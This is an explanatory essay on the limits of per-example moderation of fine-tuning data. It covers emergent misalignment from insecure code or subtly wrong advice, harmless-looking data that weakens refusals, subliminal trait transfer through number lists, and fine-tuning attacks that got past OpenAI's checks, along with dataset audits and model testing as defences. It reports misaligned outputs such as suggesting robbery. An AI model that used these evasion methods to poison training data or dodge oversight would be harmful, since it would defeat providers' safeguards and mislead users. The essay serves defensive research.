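Suppose a customer uploads 500 answers to questions about water filters. Each answer is accurate and recommends a filter that would suit the person asking, but all the filters come from the same manufacturer. Together, the answers train the model to recommend that manufacturer to everyone, so people who use it as an independent adviser get biased advice. The classifier would score each answer near zero, as it would if the recommendations were spread evenly over ten manufacturers.

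The effect of one set of examples can also depend on the other examples in the file. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found sets of examples that did little to a model on their own but gave it a new, sometimes harmful, trait when mixed with ordinary data. They conclude that telling whether part of a dataset is harmless sometimes requires knowing the rest.

Harmful files get past a per-example check for two reasons. Sometimes an example contains a fault, but the classifier checks for something else, as when a classifier for violence and hate is run on an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. A different classifier might catch that fault. In other cases, such as the water filters, even an expert would find nothing wrong with any single example, so no classifier that reads one example at a time could catch the bias.

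### Insecure code and bad advice

Insecure code is the best-known case of a fault that moderation classifiers don't score. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which was the first known case of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a quick way to make money.

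How often misaligned answers appear depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions that the team had chosen before seeing any answers. For that reason, 6% is the fairer estimate.

The team also tested whether training on code was enough to cause the effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. It seems to depend on the assistant giving a user flawed code that the user has no reason to want.

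Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and more so than training on insecure code did. Training on the correct answers did not make it misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

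The subtly wrong answers, which are harder for a classifier to find, caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grading didn't count as misaligned.

Small models can be affected too. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

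### How general the effect is

Later studies confirm that emergent misalignment exists but find it less consistent than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and compared each with a version trained on secure code. GPT-4o became more misaligned, by 13.4 percentage points on their own 240 prompts and by 23.1 points on a deception test. Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs.

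Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no misalignment. This shows that the bad answers caused the misalignment, rather than the subject or the act of fine-tuning. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

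The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but the effect was brittle. The paper suggests that some of the effect may come from surface features of the data, such as answer length, or from how researchers measure it.

The same file can also produce a fairly safe model or a misaligned one depending on the training settings, which a check on the file doesn't take into account. In five of the seven training runs in which an open model became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could have prevented the misalignment by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

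### Whether a provider's check was in force

Many of these experiments didn't test a provider's check, because the researchers trained open models on computers they controlled. Wang and colleagues worked inside OpenAI with access to GPT-4o's internal activity, so their results don't show what a customer could get past the check either. But they warn that incorrect data that looks harmless may evade safeguards that flag malicious data.

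Egler and colleagues provide better evidence. They repeated the insecure code experiment on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, along with seven other attacks on GPT models, and all eight got past the existing defences. They also ran the attack files through omni-moderation, which flagged nothing in most of them. Most of the flags it did raise were on harmless examples.

OpenAI was already checking data for its newer models by then, since it had blocked one of the files Bowen and colleagues uploaded in 2024. The models in Egler's experiments had also passed any tests OpenAI ran before making them available, since the team could send them requests. These experiments tested only OpenAI's service. Azure's check would probably accept such files too, because its four published categories don't include insecure code or bad advice.

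### Whether a better classifier would catch them

A classifier built to detect insecure code could catch many of these examples. Programmers already use software that scans code for known security flaws, and a provider could run it on training files. But the scanner would also flag insecure code that a user requested for a security course, and training on such code did not misalign the model in Betley's experiment. To distinguish the harmful examples from the harmless ones, a classifier would have to read the user's request as well as the code.

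Wrong medical advice is also detectable to some extent. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses a specialised risk score to rate answers in HealthCareMagic-100k, a public collection of medical questions and answers that researchers use for fine-tuning. Thousands of answers scored 4 or 5, which the paper counts as high-risk, and the experiment used 5,000 of them. An honest health company could therefore upload dangerous advice by accident, just by using a well-known dataset. A provider could use a similar score to warn customers.

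The provider would need something similar for law, finance, car repair and every other field in which its customers work. General language models can answer many questions in these fields, but they can't check facts that aren't public. If a training example gives a boiler's warranty as five years, only the manufacturer may know that it is really two.

Files from honest customers also contain mistakes, so a rule that rejected a file for any wrong answer would block nearly everyone. A provider could instead estimate the share of wrong answers from a random sample. If 5% of the answers in a file are wrong, a sample of 100 has only about a 0.6% chance of containing none of them ($0.95^{100}$). Choosing a limit is harder, because the share of bad data that causes visible misalignment varies so much between experiments.

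Even a classifier that found every fault in the examples would be a poor guide to how much damage they do, because the damage also depends on their format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) reports that rewriting bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, although the content stayed the same. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026), fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did.

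### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can sometimes make a model less safe even when no single example is at fault. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on everyday instructions and answers can weaken a model's refusals. Asif and Amiri later found a similar effect with narrower data. They tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and both models became substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced safety more.

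Some harmless examples weaken refusals much more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples selected for this effect, and it then complied with more than 70% of harmful requests. After training on randomly chosen harmless examples, it complied with fewer than 20%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also treats it as established that the choice of harmless examples affects how much safety a model loses.

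He and colleagues selected the examples by measuring how the model processes them, which the text alone doesn't show. A provider has the model and could make similar measurements, so checking single examples could still be of some use. But many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions. A check that rejected them would also block a lot of homework help, and the people who wrote those examples would not know why they were rejected.

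Odd but harmless data may also cause emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues used a dataset in which the assistant professes unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, tuned a GPT model on harmless answers full of toilet talk. Most of the model's later answers were still harmless, but a follow-up post, *will non dual crap cause emergent misalignment*, reports that some were seriously harmful. The follow-up found no such effect with another odd but harmless dataset. These two posts describe small, informal experiments, which suggest that the effect is possible but don't show how common it is.

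### Subliminal learning

The clearest case of a fault that nobody could read in an example comes from Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered what they call subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
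3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names the teacher's animal, although it trained only on numbers. The filter in step 3 is stricter than any moderation classifier because it removes every word. Cloud's team found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so OpenAI's check on training data didn't prevent it.

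Harmful traits can spread in the same way as a love of cats. According to Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, students have become misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. In their own experiments, misalignment spread even when the student wrote all the text and the misaligned teacher only scored it. They conclude that safety depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data.

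This could happen to an honest customer. Suppose a software company fine-tunes a model on its old code, which is full of security flaws, and the model becomes misaligned without anyone noticing. The company later uses that model to write training data for a customer-service assistant and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on that data. Even if every answer about deliveries and refunds is correct, the new model could inherit some of the misalignment.

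### Why numbers can carry a trait

Cloud's team gave a mathematical explanation for teachers and students that start from the same weights. In simplified form, let $\delta$ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On a prompt $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\,\delta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, a single step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by:

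$$\Delta = \eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\, \delta$$

The part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to:

$$\delta^\top \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\,\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it where it is. This argument holds only for small changes and a shared starting point, and it doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to behave differently.

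Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. The preference didn't transfer for animals whose vector didn't change the original model's preferences, such as raccoons and giraffes.

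The signal can lie partly in statistics of the whole file. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a teacher model used each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The random lists still passed on 40–92% as much of the preference as the original lists in small Pythia models, and 5–36% as much in OLMo models. A single list of ten numbers shows almost nothing about frequencies across 10,000 lists.

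### When subliminal learning happens

The effect is strongest when the teacher and the student are copies of the same model. Researchers at first thought this was a requirement, and Blank and colleagues explained it by arguing that different models represent the same trait in different ways. But Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. They counted the runs in which a student's preference for the animal was higher than in every comparison student trained on neutral numbers, and measured the increase in those runs:

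| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

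The effect can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is then rare and usually tiny. The models in these tests were small, and the last three rows would hardly matter to a provider.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In their best setting with the model's usual system message, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was 12.9% when they left out the system message during testing. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, but Tang and colleagues found some when they trained all the weights of a smaller model.

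This method is awkward for an attacker because it may require a harmful version of the same base model to write the data. It matters more as a test of per-example moderation. If data with every word removed can change a model's preferences, a file isn't necessarily safe just because every example passes moderation.

### What the filter is still good for

Attackers can exploit the same limit. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that training data made up of individually harmless-looking examples can evade any detector that checks examples one at a time.

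Per-example moderation is still useful even if a skilled attacker can evade it. Without it, anyone can easily remove a model's refusals with a few openly harmful examples. Evading it takes more knowledge and time, and some attackers will give up or make a mistake that the provider notices. Moderation also catches harmful examples that honest customers upload by accident and don't try to disguise.

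Dropping the filter because it's incomplete would also save a provider very little money, and it would make the easiest attack possible again.

This reply is convincing as long as the provider doesn't assume that a file is safe because it passed the filter. The provider can also examine the dataset as a whole and test the finished model, both of which can reveal information that a single example lacks.

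### Reading the whole dataset

In the water filter example, counting the recommendations across the whole file would quickly reveal the problem. If ten manufacturers made equally suitable products, a fair adviser would recommend each about 50 times in 500 answers. In this file, one manufacturer receives all 500 recommendations.

Whether to reject the file would depend on how the customer plans to use the assistant, which the count doesn't show. A manufacturer's assistant on its own website is supposed to recommend the manufacturer's filters, but on a comparison site, an assistant trained on the same file would deceive visitors. A reviewer who finds the pattern can ask the customer about it, but a classifier that scores each answer alone gives the reviewer no reason to ask.

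Egler and colleagues' auditing agent is a test of how well an AI system can do this kind of review. They varied what the agent could use and measured how many attacks it detected at a 1% false positive rate:

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| A standard test of the tuned model with harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and its own questions to both models | 20.3% |
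| The training data, its own questions and the standard test | 35.6% |
| All tools, including tests adapted to the file | 56.2% |

The training data alone was slightly more useful to the agent than the standard test alone, and having both was better than having either. With all the tools, the agent caught some instances of every attack, but subliminal learning was the hardest to detect. This is to be expected, since an auditor learns little more from reading 10,000 lists of numbers than from reading one.

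The 1% false positive rate is based on only 100 audits of harmless jobs, one of which raised a false alarm. The agent also gave high risk scores to a dataset about proteins and disease because it mistook the contents for false medical information. An agent that reads more of the file can still misjudge specialist data.

An audit that used the training data and questioned both models cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. The version with all the tools is more effective but costs more, so a provider could reserve it for files that look unusual.

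### Testing the finished model

Testing the finished model can reveal harm from any source, including data that no reader would fault. The result also reflects the training settings and the base model. But it depends on the questions asked, as the two rates for Betley's model showed, and a test with only a few questions could easily miss a problem that appears at the lower rate.

The provider can use the training file to choose better test questions. Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers in three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. A provider that receives a file of medical tutoring should therefore test the model on tutoring in other subjects, not just on medical questions. Li and colleagues found that a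 tuned model generally misbehaved more on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data.

The provider holds the weights, so it can also examine the model's internal activity. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the change in the "toxic persona" pattern perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and a provider usually doesn't.

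The biased adviser would still pass the standard tests that OpenAI and Microsoft have described, because none of the test categories covers unfair product recommendations. To find the bias, someone would have to notice the pattern in the file and then prompt both the original model and the tuned one to recommend a water filter, perhaps a hundred times each. If the manufacturer appears in 12 of the original model's answers and 95 of the tuned model's, the provider has measured an effect that isn't visible in any one of the 500 training examples.
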